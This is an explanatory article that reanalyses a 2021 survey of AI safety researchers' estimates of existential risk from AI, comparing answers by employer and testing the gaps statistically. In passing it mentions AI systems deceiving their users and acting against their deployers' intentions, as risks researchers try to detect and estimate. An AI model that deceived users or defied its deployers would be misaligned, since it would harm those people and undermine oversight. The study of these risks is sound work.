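# Surveys of AI safety researchers compared by employer

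## The organisations and the question in 2020 and 2021

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some work for labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and others work at universities, at nonprofits, or for a philanthropic funder that pays for much of the field. They have long disagreed about how large the danger is. In August 2020 and May 2021, members of this small community surveyed their colleagues about the risk of an AI catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. The 2020 scenario survey, which 75 people answered, dealt mainly with the form such a catastrophe might take. The 2021 probability survey dealt with how likely it was. Of the 44 people who replied, some gave figures as low as 2 per cent and one gave 98. The 2021 form also had a space for the respondent's employer, and the survey's author published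 the raw replies, so anyone can check whether staff at OpenAI, a lab, gave different numbers from researchers at nonprofits and universities.

### What the respondents had to estimate

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, did much of the work on the idea. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, traces this work from early papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020, a few months before the first of the two surveys.

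The second half of the definition makes it much broader than extinction. Suppose a small group uses AI to set up a world dictatorship, with surveillance so complete that no later generation can remove it. This would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and the population stayed at eight billion for thousands of years, because people would have permanently lost whatever future they could have made under their own direction. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would not count, provided the survivors could rebuild.

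Researchers have no agreed threshold for "drastic", so two people who expect the same future can give different probabilities. When readers discussed the 2021 survey online, its author said that losing a tenth of the future's value would qualify. One reader replied that some people who care about the long-term future would regard keeping the other nine tenths as more or less a win.

The respondents also did two kinds of work. Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, for example by finding a way to detect that a system is deceiving its users. Strategy researchers study the governance, forecasting and policy of advanced AI, including questions such as whether two competing companies would both bear the cost of using that detection method. Some researchers do both. FHI hired its first technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 and added a governance programme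 in 2017. By then, Sandberg recounts, its staff had concluded that a technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to put it into practice.

### The employers, then and since

OpenAI was becoming a commercial company. In May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and soon afterwards it launched its first commercial product by selling access to its models. That December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with a handful of colleagues. The project became Anthropic. As a result, OpenAI's staff in May 2021 differed somewhat from the group that had built GPT-3.

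DeepMind, the other large lab of the time, started in London in 2010 and became part of Google in 2014. Its safety research included training systems from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a system's output steer its training. It also included recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge work too difficult for them to assess alone. In April 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group, were combining under that name. In the surveys' period, "DeepMind" therefore meant a smaller organisation than the present one.

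The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then in Berkeley, California, did mathematical and conceptual research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without disaster. Since 2017 it had mainly sought foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the process of small repeated corrections that developers use to train modern systems. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed". The same document describes the research leadership as pessimistic about most of the alternatives being pursued elsewhere. MIRI had given up on its main plan five months before the 2021 survey reached its researchers.

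MIRI (2025) says that its work was mainly technical until about 2022, and that it has since turned to communications and governance. It has a team for each, both working for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, and still does a small amount of technical research. In 2025 Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller whose title states its thesis. MIRI was still issuing policy memos in October 2026.

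The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded in 2005, brought together philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to work on big questions about humanity's future. Its best-known subjects included AI safety and AI governance. It had around 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and in 2021 the governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI shut on 16 April 2024, according to both Sandberg and the institute's closing statement. Because FHI had a large governance team and MIRI's research was technical, differences between the two employers' survey results could partly reflect differences in occupation.

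In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Its best-known idea is that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what they do, so that it has a reason to defer to them. CHAI was still running at Berkeley in 2025.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Besides making grants, it employed researchers who studied when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that the organisation had worked mainly as outsourced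 staff for Good Ventures for most of its history, and that it now advises many donors.

People and money often moved among these six organisations. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, and its £13.3 million grant to FHI in 2018 was the largest donation Oxford's philosophy faculty had then received. The interviewer Rob Wiblin introduces Jan Leike, a technical safety researcher, as a former postdoctoral researcher at FHI who went on to DeepMind and has led alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI since 2021. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, says he spent four years at DeepMind. Stuart Armstrong of FHI was also a research associate of MIRI at the same time, and wrote a paper with Leike and two others at DeepMind. An employer's name on a survey form therefore shows where somebody worked in one particular month, but is weak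 evidence of where their opinions came from.

Both surveys closed well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the release seemed to have changed what many groups were willing to discuss, including human extinction. Opinion inside the organisations also changed. According to the *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart 2024), MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. The survey answers are therefore evidence of what some researchers thought in 2020 and 2021, not of what they or their successors think now.

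### Why an employer might matter

If researchers at one organisation give higher estimates than researchers at another, the difference could have at least three causes, and more than one may operate at once.

The selection hypothesis is that people choose where to work partly by what they already believe. Someone who expects the labs' methods to fail has little reason to join a lab. MIRI's leadership said in 2020 that its next projects would probably not look like the ones popular elsewhere, so people who find the labs' methods promising have little reason to work there. Departures also sort people by what they believe. Some of MIRI's staff left when it dropped its main line of research, and the group that left OpenAI expected to concentrate more on research and less on products. If selection is the explanation, researchers' estimates already differed before they joined their employers.

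Under the influence hypothesis, the difference develops after people join, because colleagues persuade one another. These were close-knit workplaces. Sandberg remembers often failing to reach his own office at FHI because he got into research conversations on the way. Many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in quarantine groups in the countryside. Newcomers might move towards their colleagues' view, and two offices that began with similar opinions could end up with very different ones. Influence would also make the survey answers weaker evidence, because colleagues who have argued a question out together do not give independent answers.

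The incentive hypothesis attributes differences in researchers' risk estimates to what their employers reward. A lab pays its researchers out of a business that depends on building more capable systems, and a researcher who came to think the work intolerably dangerous would have to consider resigning. Nonprofits also have incentives, because their donors need to believe that the danger they are giving money to reduce is serious. MIRI based its appeal for $6 million at the end of 2025 on the claim that superintelligence would be lethal by default. Incentives could lower estimates at one employer and raise them at another, either by changing what researchers believe or by changing only what they are willing to write on a form that colleagues and journalists may later see.

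The three hypotheses have different implications for a researcher who moves from a university to a lab. If selection fully explains the differences between employers, the researcher's estimate would stay the same. If colleagues influence the estimate, it would shift towards the new colleagues' figure over the following months, and faster in an office where people talk a great deal. If incentives affect it, it could change as soon as the salary does, and the change might be smaller in anonymous answers if the pressure is only on what people say.

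### Means and medians

Comparing employers requires a single figure for each group of answers, such as the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of answers.

The mean and the median can differ a great deal when a few people give very high answers. If five researchers put the risk at 5, 10, 10, 15 and 90 per cent, the mean is 26 per cent, although four of the five gave a lower figure, and the median is 10 per cent. If the researcher who said 90 had not responded, the mean would fall to 10 per cent and the median would still be 10.

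A median can also change sharply when a group is very small and its members disagree. If three people answer 5, 10 and 60 per cent, the median is 10 per cent, but a fourth answer of 60 per cent raises it to 35. In the 2021 survey, only 27 people named an employer, and they came from five organisations.

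## The May 2021 survey and its answers by organisation

The 2021 probability survey came out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people working on AI risk use. In late April 2021, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. Joe Carlsmith did this work for Open Philanthropy, though the estimate was a personal one. Two days later Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that this meant being 95 per cent sure no such disaster would happen, which seemed to him far too confident.

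Bensinger backed the objection with a claim he had first made in September 2017, after private correspondence with other researchers. He had said that at least 80 per cent of AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than a 10 per cent probability to a permanent and drastic loss of future value caused by the research community's failure to solve one or more technical safety problems. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, offered the same day to bet against this. Carlsmith replied that, outside MIRI, the claim was hard to reconcile with what he had seen. He added that he had consulted a number of such specialists for the report. On 1 May Bensinger wrote that he was emailing Shah and that they might check the claim with a survey. He sent one out on 3 May.

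He originally planned to ask technical safety researchers at the five organisations in his claim a single question. Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and strategy researchers, and Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, proposed something like the second question.

### Recipients and respondents

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a survey sent to about 117 people, of whom 44 (roughly 38 per cent) replied by the closing date of 26 May. Bensinger wrote directly to the 17 people on MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. At OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, he asked a representative to pass the survey to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. Some people did not get it until 17 May.

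The figure of 117 is a rough estimate. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory. FHI's representative preferred to include too many people than too few, and thought that five to eight of them might not belong. Barnes posted the survey in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members, told them to answer only if they fitted Bensinger's description, and guessed how many did, so any response rate calculated for OpenAI from this is unreliable.

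Respondents could tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research, and another for governance research or strategy analysis. Twenty-six ticked only the technical box, ten ticked only the strategy box, two ticked both, and six ticked neither.

Naming an employer was optional, and 17 people left the space blank. According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, which Bensinger posted a few days before the results, this group combines people who had no affiliation with people who chose not to give one. Former OpenAI staff can't be identified in the data either, because Bensinger removed names and standardised the employers before publishing the answers, and he gave former staff no separate category. They could be among the blanks, under a new employer, or conceivably among the six people listed under OpenAI. This rules out an informative comparison between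 researchers who had just left a lab and those who stayed.

People with strong views may also have been more willing to reply, as Bensinger warned. He checked whether his MIRI colleagues had replied at an unusual rate and found that they made up about 15 per cent of recipients and 19 per cent of respondents who named an employer. This is mildly reassuring, but it leaves out respondents who did not name an employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI. Recipients also knew that Bensinger worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, and he acknowledged that this could have influenced their answers.

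### The research question and the intent question

Both questions asked for the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The research question (Q1) asked about a loss caused by humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the intent question (Q2) about one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

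In a note, Bensinger gave a standard of comparison for "not enough" research. In his hypothetical world, whole-brain emulation, which would run a working copy of a person's brain on a computer, lets ten thousand top researchers collaborate on technical safety for what they experience as 200 years. They finish well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Nothing else about the world changes. In Q1, he asked how likely it is that our actual future will be drastically worse than the future of that world. He added that he did not want a comparison with a world where God hands over the perfect program.

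The note makes Q1 a question about two things at once: how likely a catastrophe is, and how much research could do about it. For someone who thinks only of catastrophes that come from AI systems defying their deployers' intentions, the two answers are connected in a simple way:

Q1 = Q2 × (the share of those catastrophes that the huge research effort would have prevented)

One respondent, who named no employer, answered 20 per cent to Q1 and 90 per cent to Q2, which gives a share of 20/90, or about 22 per cent, on this formula. On this reading, the respondent expects AI systems to go disastrously against their deployers' wishes, and thinks the ten thousand researchers would not have averted this in nearly four cases out of five. The respondent also commented that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient, and that clearing the hurdle would take a much wider range of efforts,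 which is consistent with this reading.

A technical researcher at MIRI who answered 26 and 66 per cent listed reasons why a research success might not save anyone. Whoever builds the decisive system might apply the solution badly or not at all. Making a system safe might always make it less capable, so competition would push developers towards the unsafe version. The problem might also have no solution, even with 200 years to work on it.

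Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 put Q2 above Q1 and nine gave the same figure for both. The other five put Q1 higher, which the formula does not allow. At least two of the five did so because they included dangers that better research could remove but that did not involve an AI system disobeying anyone. One of these two, who answered 10 per cent to Q1 and 5 per cent to Q2, reasoned that such a large research effort might produce technical fixes for failures of international coordination, and mentioned nuclear war and climate change among the possible disasters.

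Q2 is therefore a more direct way to compare how dangerous each employer's researchers thought misaligned AI was. Two researchers who agree about the danger can still give very different answers to Q1 if one has more confidence in research than the other.

### What people answered

The mean answers were about 30 per cent for Q1 and 40 per cent for Q2, and the medians were 20 and 30 per cent. Answers varied widely. On Q1, 16 of the 43 respondents said 10 per cent or less and 11 said 50 per cent or more. Those 11 answers make up over three fifths of the sum of all Q1 answers, which is why the mean is so far above the median.

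The forty-fourth respondent gave ranges instead of single numbers, 10 to 50 per cent for Q1 and 10 to 90 per cent for Q2, explaining that the probabilities kept changing. This respondent was more comfortable saying that the problem was among the most valuable in the world to work on, and that those working on it should assume nobody else would solve it. The averages here exclude these ranges.

Shah had commented on drafts of the questions. In a newsletter two weeks after the results came out, Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, called the headline figures "ridiculously non-robust" and full of selection biases. He asked readers not to cite the survey as showing that experts predict a 30 per cent chance of doom.

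The same warning applies even more to any one employer's average, since the largest group had ten members. The table gives each group's mean, calculated from the raw answers, and its lowest and highest answers.

| Employer named | Respondents | Q1 mean | Q1 range | Q2 mean | Q2 range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 2–25% | 21% | 2–30% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 8–50% | 27% | 10–56% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 10–68% | 39% | 15–63% |
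| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 5–25% | 35% | 6–50% |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 26–98% | 80% | 66–98% |
| None named | 17 (16 averaged) | 33% | 3–92% | 45% | 3–95% |
| All | 44 (43 averaged) | 30% | 2–98% | 40% | 2–98% |

OpenAI's staff gave the lowest average on both questions and MIRI's the highest, by a wide margin. The two groups' answers did not overlap on either question. On Q2, every OpenAI respondent answered 30 per cent or lower and every MIRI respondent answered 66 or higher. The gap was much smaller on Q1, where OpenAI's highest answer was 25 per cent and MIRI's lowest was 26. The two groups had only eleven respondents between them, but their answers do not look like samples from the same population.

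MIRI's answers also differ from those of everyone else who named an employer. In the comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, Bensinger gave the combined means for the 22 people at the other four organisations as about 19 per cent for Q1 and 28 per cent for Q2. OpenAI's averages are six to seven points lower. The table therefore shows a very large difference between MIRI and the rest, and a much smaller one between OpenAI and the remaining nonprofits and universities. Either difference could shrink in a comparison of medians or of people in the same occupation.

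The ranking of the middle organisations depends on the question. Open Philanthropy's four respondents gave estimates close to those of OpenAI's respondents on Q1 and higher than those of FHI's on Q2. Two of the four gave 50 per cent to Q2 but only 15 or 20 per cent to Q1. One of them explained that work on deployment mattered a great deal and did not count as technical research. The Q2 answers suggest that staff at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI viewed the danger differently, despite their similar answers to Q1, but four respondents are weak evidence.

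CHAI's figure of 39 per cent is the midpoint between the answers of two researchers, one fairly optimistic and the other who thought catastrophe more likely than not. The first had spent about three minutes on the question, after many days thinking about related ones. The second had rounded to the nearest three percentage points, and added that a few more hours' thought or a different mood could easily change the answers by tens of points.

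No respondent said they worked at DeepMind, although its representative had received the survey. Some of its researchers may have answered without saying where they worked. The published 2021 data on labs cover only six people, all at OpenAI, so they cannot show whether OpenAI was typical.

Respondents who left the employer space blank were more pessimistic on average than those at OpenAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy on both questions, and more pessimistic than CHAI's two respondents on Q2 only. Five of the 16 who gave single numbers put Q1 at 60 per cent or more. If some of those five worked at a lab, the lab average is too low. Two of them answered 92 and 80 per cent, and adding them to the OpenAI group would raise its mean from 13 to 31 per cent. The comparison therefore depends heavily on who chose to name their employer. There is no evidence that either of the two worked at OpenAI, and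 they could as easily have worked at MIRI.

### The 2017 claim against the results

The survey let Bensinger test the claim that had started the argument. Nineteen respondents named MIRI, FHI, CHAI or OpenAI and ticked at least one of the two research boxes. Eleven of them (58 per cent) gave Q1 a probability above 10 per cent, as did ten of the 15 who did technical research (67 per cent). Bensinger called the first result "a far cry" from the 80 per cent he had predicted. He attributed the difference at least partly to changes in the field since 2017, but accepted that the result also cast some doubt on the original claim.

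The claim failed by as wide a margin as it did largely because it required answers of more than 10 per cent, and five of the 19 answered exactly 10. If Bensinger had written "at least 10 per cent" in 2017, he would have been right, since 16 of the 19, or 84 per cent, gave answers that high. People who are unsure of a probability often choose round figures like 10, and ten respondents across the whole survey gave exactly that answer to Q1. Because 10 per cent was the most popular answer, a threshold set there was bound to give an unstable result.

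The research question (Q1) was also an imperfect test of the 2017 claim, which was about the research community failing to solve a problem. Someone who believed that no amount of research could solve it would have agreed with the claim but given a low answer to Q1. On the intent question, 15 of the 19 gave answers above 10 per cent, one person short of the 80 per cent mark.

Excluding MIRI makes the result much worse for Bensinger. All five MIRI respondents exceeded 10 per cent on Q1, but only six of the 14 at FHI, CHAI and OpenAI did. This supports Carlsmith's doubt about researchers outside MIRI. Bensinger had apparently generalised from his colleagues' views to those of researchers elsewhere. He had tried to guard against this by forming the 2017 estimate in discussion with a researcher he trusted from outside MIRI.

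### Different readings of the same words

Many respondents attached comments, and several of these show that people interpreted the same question differently. A technical researcher at OpenAI answered 15 per cent to Q1 and 30 per cent to Q2. For Q1, the respondent assumed that the ten thousand researchers in the thought experiment would finish their work and hand a kind of blueprint to the people building AGI, who might or might not follow it. If the ten thousand were to build the system themselves over the 200 years, the respondent would have been far more optimistic and given Q1 about the same probability as Q2.

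Some respondents also imagined a less ambitious comparison world than the one Bensinger's note described. A MIRI researcher who gave Q1 50 per cent was picturing alignment research going "much better" than at present, rather than the note's ideal civilisational effort. A smaller effort would presumably prevent fewer catastrophes, so the researcher might have given a higher figure had they followed the note.

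Q2 was also ambiguous, and two FHI researchers gave different estimates for different readings. A strategy researcher answered 50 per cent, including futures in which nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI. Humanity might need such AI to achieve anything close to the best possible future, the respondent reasoned, so its absence would also be a drastic loss and would fit Q2's wording, though in a nearly vacuous sense. The respondent's estimate was about 15 per cent on the narrow reading they found most plausible. A technical researcher answered 56 per cent, assuming that Q2 was about AI systems doing things that are bad for the future as a whole. This respondent gave 38 per cent for the literal reading, which was about AI systems departing from their deployers' intentions, because those intentions may be bad and disobeying them could sometimes improve the outcome.

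Using the alternative figures from these two comments lowers FHI's mean on the intent question from 26.8 to 21.5 per cent, which nearly removes the difference from OpenAI's 20.7. Other respondents might also have adjusted their numbers if offered a choice of readings, so 21.5 is not a better estimate of what FHI respondents thought. But the change does show that wording alone can produce a gap of six points.

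Wording has much less effect on the gap between MIRI and OpenAI. The MIRI respondent who gave the survey's highest answer to Q1, 98 per cent, gave 96 to Q2 and considered whether a catastrophe would count as unintended if the deployers did not care what happened. The respondent decided that it would, because even careless people would have vaguely expected something other than instant death. Otherwise, the respondent's answer to Q2 might have been 85 per cent, which would lower MIRI's mean by about two points, from 80 to 78.

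One reader of the results wondered whether some respondents gave the highest answers by mistake, estimating how likely a catastrophe would be *if* humanity did too little research and forgetting to allow for the chance that it does enough. For example, someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of too little research, and a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe in that case, should answer 45 per cent to Q1 but might write 90. Another commenter replied that they knew at least one person in the field whose probabilities were as high as those in the survey, but could not say whether that person had taken part. The MIRI comment about instant death does not read like a mistake of this kind either.

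### How much loss is drastic

One technical safety researcher was also confused by the phrase "drastically less than it could have been", which appeared in both questions, because it could describe either a destroyed world or a wonderful future that could have been even better. The researcher would have given a higher probability under the second reading than under the first, and answered 20 per cent to each question as a compromise between the two.

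Readers raised the same point on the forum. One asked whether the loss was relative or absolute, since the future could contain so much value that losing even a thousandth of it might count as drastic on an absolute scale. Bensinger replied that he had meant a large relative change and had thought the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI", would make this clear.

Bensinger himself counted the loss of a tenth of the future's possible value as an existential catastrophe. A commenter quoted Toby Ord's definition, under which an existential catastrophe leaves very little of humanity's potential. By that definition, a future that kept 60 per cent of its possible value would be disappointing but not an existential catastrophe. Bensinger thought it odd not to call such a loss a catastrophe, but he accepted that his definition was nonstandard. He said it was perhaps good that he had left it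 out of the survey, since respondents had probably stayed closer to Ord's.

The choice of definition could change an answer substantially. Suppose a researcher sees a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys nearly all of the future's value and a further 20 per cent chance that it destroys between a tenth and a half of it. The researcher should answer 10 per cent under Ord's definition and 30 per cent under Bensinger's. That 20-point gap is larger than the gap between the Q1 averages for OpenAI and FHI.

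Bensinger had deliberately left the threshold vague. He argued that in many AI catastrophes the losses are so extreme that the exact threshold hardly matters, and he did not want people to get stuck choosing between 50 and 80 per cent when a failure would almost always mean losing 98 per cent or more. The vague wording works for respondents who picture the catastrophe as he did, but less well for someone worried about a future that is stable, comfortable and much poorer than it could have been. Bensinger said he might specify a number if he ran the survey again.

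## How much of the employer gap survives a closer look

Bensinger posted only a few group averages from the 2021 probability survey and invited others to do their own analysis. The calculations in this section are new and use his published spreadsheet. They test whether OpenAI's low average reflects a difference between a lab and other employers, or comes from MIRI's very high answers, the mix of occupations and the people who named no employer. Most use the intent question (Q2), because answers to the research question (Q1) also depend on how much respondents think research could achieve.

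| Group | People | Q1 mean | Q1 median | Q2 mean | Q2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 12.5% | 21% | 26% |
| MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy | 21 | 33% | 20% | 42% | 50% |
| FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy | 16 | 21% | 12.5% | 30% | 25% |
| OpenAI, technical researchers only | 5 | 11% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| FHI and CHAI, technical researchers only | 5 | 31% | 20% | 37% | 40% |
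| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The results match the averages Bensinger gave in the comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, except for the median Q1 answer of the 22 people at employers other than MIRI. He put it at 10 per cent, but it is 12.5 per cent in the spreadsheet.

### Taking MIRI out

More than half of the gap between OpenAI and the four nonprofits and universities comes from MIRI's five respondents. On Q2, OpenAI's mean is 21 per cent, and the mean for the 21 people at the nonprofits and universities is 42. MIRI's respondents contribute 45 per cent of the sum of those 21 people's answers. Without them, the mean falls to 30 per cent and the gap shrinks from 22 points to 10. On Q1, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8.

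A comparison without MIRI is more informative about labs in general, because including MIRI makes the size of the gap depend on how many of its researchers happened to reply. With ten MIRI respondents instead of five, and the same MIRI average, the non-lab mean would have been 49 per cent, even if every answer from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy had stayed the same. There is still a case for including MIRI if the question is whether people outside labs see more danger than people inside them, since MIRI is a nonprofit.

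The medians for OpenAI and the remaining 16 people are almost the same, at 26 and 25 per cent on Q2 and 12.5 per cent each on Q1. It would be easy to conclude that the gap has gone. The individual answers to Q2 show why that would be a mistake:

- OpenAI: 2, 10, 22, 30, 30, 30
- FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy: 6, 10, 10, 10, 12, 15, 15, 15, 35, 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 56, 63

Of the 16 people outside OpenAI, eight answered 15 per cent or less and eight answered 35 per cent or more. Their median of 25 per cent is the midpoint of the gap between the two groups, so it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. It is also very unstable. One fewer reply from the more worried group would have lowered it to 15 per cent, and one fewer from the less worried group would have raised it to 35.

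Four of OpenAI's six answers fall inside the empty stretch, so its staff were less likely than the others to give either a high figure or a very low one. Two of the six (a third) answered 15 per cent or less, compared with half of the 16 at nonprofits and universities.

None of the six OpenAI respondents gave an answer above 30 per cent, while eight of the other 16 did. If six answers were picked at random from all 22, the chance of getting none of the eight high ones would be about 4 per cent. That would be fairly strong evidence if the dividing line had been chosen in advance, but it was drawn after looking at the answers, at the point where it makes OpenAI look most unusual. The comparison of means has the advantage of not needing a dividing line.

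### Comparing people who do the same work

Five of OpenAI's six respondents described themselves as technical safety researchers, and the sixth ticked neither the technical nor the strategy research box. Of the 16 respondents at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, five were technical researchers, seven did strategy research and four ticked neither box. The comparison so far has therefore been between a mostly technical group and a mostly non-technical one.

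Among the 16, technical researchers were the most worried. Their mean answer to Q2 was 37 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for both the strategy researchers and those who ticked neither box. The many non-technical respondents lower the average of the 16 towards OpenAI's, so comparing the two averages understates the difference.

Among technical researchers only, the mean answers to Q2 are 20 per cent at OpenAI and 37 per cent at FHI and CHAI, a gap of 16 points when calculated before rounding. The medians no longer agree, at 30 and 40 per cent. On Q1 the means are 11 and 31 per cent. Open Philanthropy is excluded because none of its four respondents ticked the technical box. Strategy researchers can't be compared in the same way because nobody from OpenAI ticked only the strategy box.

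So a gap returns, but it now rests on ten people:

- OpenAI: 2, 10, 30, 30, 30
- FHI and CHAI: 10, 15, 40, 56, 63

Two of the five respondents outside OpenAI gave answers as low as those of OpenAI's less worried staff. The other three, two from FHI and one from CHAI, account for the whole difference. They include the FHI researcher whose answer of 56 per cent falls to 38 per cent on a literal reading of the question, and the CHAI researcher whose answer of 63 per cent could easily have been much higher or lower.

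### How often chance would produce the same gap

A permutation test checks whether a difference this large would be surprising if employer had nothing to do with the answers. Its logic goes back to an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which is the opening example in *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024). A colleague said she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four had the milk poured first, so someone guessing would get them all right one time in 70.

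The same reasoning applies to the ten technical researchers. If employer made no difference to the answers, each of the 252 possible groups of five answers would be equally likely to be OpenAI's. OpenAI's five answers add up to 102, and the test counts how many of the 252 groups have a total of 102 or less.

Four of the ten answers are low (2, 10, 10 and 15) and six are higher (30, 30, 30, 40, 56 and 63).

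1. A group with all four low answers has a total of at most 100, whichever higher answer joins them. There are six such groups.
2. With three low answers and two higher ones, 21 groups total 102 or less.
3. With two low answers and three higher ones, only two groups qualify. Both consist of 2, 10, 30, 30 and 30. One is OpenAI's real group, and the other replaces OpenAI's answer of 10 with the identical answer from FHI.
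4. With fewer than two low answers, the total is always above 102.

That makes 29 groups out of 252, or about 0.12. If the employer labels were unrelated to the answers, OpenAI would still come out this low roughly one time in nine. This one-sided figure includes only gaps in which OpenAI is lower. Including equally large gaps in the other direction doubles it to 58 out of 252, or 0.23, which is the fairer number for anyone who had no prior reason to expect OpenAI to be lower. Researchers in many fields take a result seriously only when the figure is below 0.05.

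On Q1 the one-sided result is 24 out of 252, or about 0.10. On Q2 it is 0.12, or 0.15 if the FHI researcher's 56 is replaced with the 38 from the literal reading.

A permutation test comparing OpenAI's six with all 16 people at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, whatever their occupation, also gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.15. But a permutation test strictly checks whether two groups come from the same distribution, including the same spread. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that it can give misleading results about a difference in means when the groups differ in both size and spread, even in large samples. Here the smaller group also has the narrower spread, which makes the p-value too high. The standard Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, gives about 0.09. The comparison of five technical researchers with five others largely avoids this problem because the groups are the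 same size.

A more basic difficulty is that the survey was not an experiment. In *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, Hemerik and Goeman (2019) distinguish two situations in which people use tests that shuffle labels. In the tea experiment, Fisher put the cups in random order, and that alone justifies the test. Another of Fisher's examples compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. No one can assign nationality at random, so the test depends on both groups having been drawn at random from their populations.

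Bensinger's survey meets neither condition, because nobody assigned researchers to employers and the respondents were whoever chose to reply. Colleagues' answers may also not be independent, and a test that treats them as independent would then make a gap look more surprising than it is. The figure of 0.12 is best read as describing how unusual the arrangement of these ten answers is, not as the probability that OpenAI's staff as a whole had the same views as everyone else.

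### What a weak result leaves open

It would be just as wrong to conclude that OpenAI's researchers did not differ from the others. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of scientific papers make this mistake by presenting a statistically non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The p-value calculation assumes that there is no difference, so a high p-value cannot confirm that assumption. It may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference.

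Halsey recommends showing that two groups are practically the same by first choosing the largest difference that would not matter, then checking whether the data rule out anything larger. If a gap of less than 10 percentage points between employers would not matter, the data would need to rule out gaps of 10 points or more. For the ten technical researchers, an approximate 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value nine times in ten) runs from OpenAI being 7 points higher to 40 points lower. The interval contains zero, so the data do not establish a gap. But it also contains gaps of up to 40 points, well above that threshold, so the data do not show that the employers are practically the same either.

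Halsey also gives a formula for how strongly a p-value can favour a real difference. For the two-sided p-value of 0.23, the limit is about 1.1, so the answers are at most about 1.1 times as probable if there is a difference as if there is none. The survey therefore gives readers almost no reason to change their minds about whether labs attract or produce more relaxed researchers.

More respondents would have made a true gap easier to detect. With answers as spread out as these, a survey would need roughly 20 technical researchers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 16 points.

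### The same test on MIRI

The five respondents from MIRI answered 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent on Q2. The highest answer from the other 22 people who named an employer was 63. There are 80,730 ways to choose five people out of these 27, and only MIRI's five give a total that high. If people's answers were unrelated to their employer, the chance of this would be 1 in 80,730.

Occupation does not explain the gap between employers. All five MIRI respondents ticked the box for technical research, and one of them also ticked the box for strategy. They still hold the five highest places when compared only with the ten technical researchers at OpenAI, FHI and CHAI, a result that would occur by chance once in 3,003 times.

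The complete separation depends on a three-point gap between MIRI's lowest answer and the CHAI researcher's 63, but the conclusion would hold without it. If that researcher had said 73, four of the 80,730 possible groups, or about 1 in 20,000, would have totals as high as MIRI's. The groups do overlap on Q1, where one MIRI respondent answered 26 per cent, lower than three people at FHI and CHAI.

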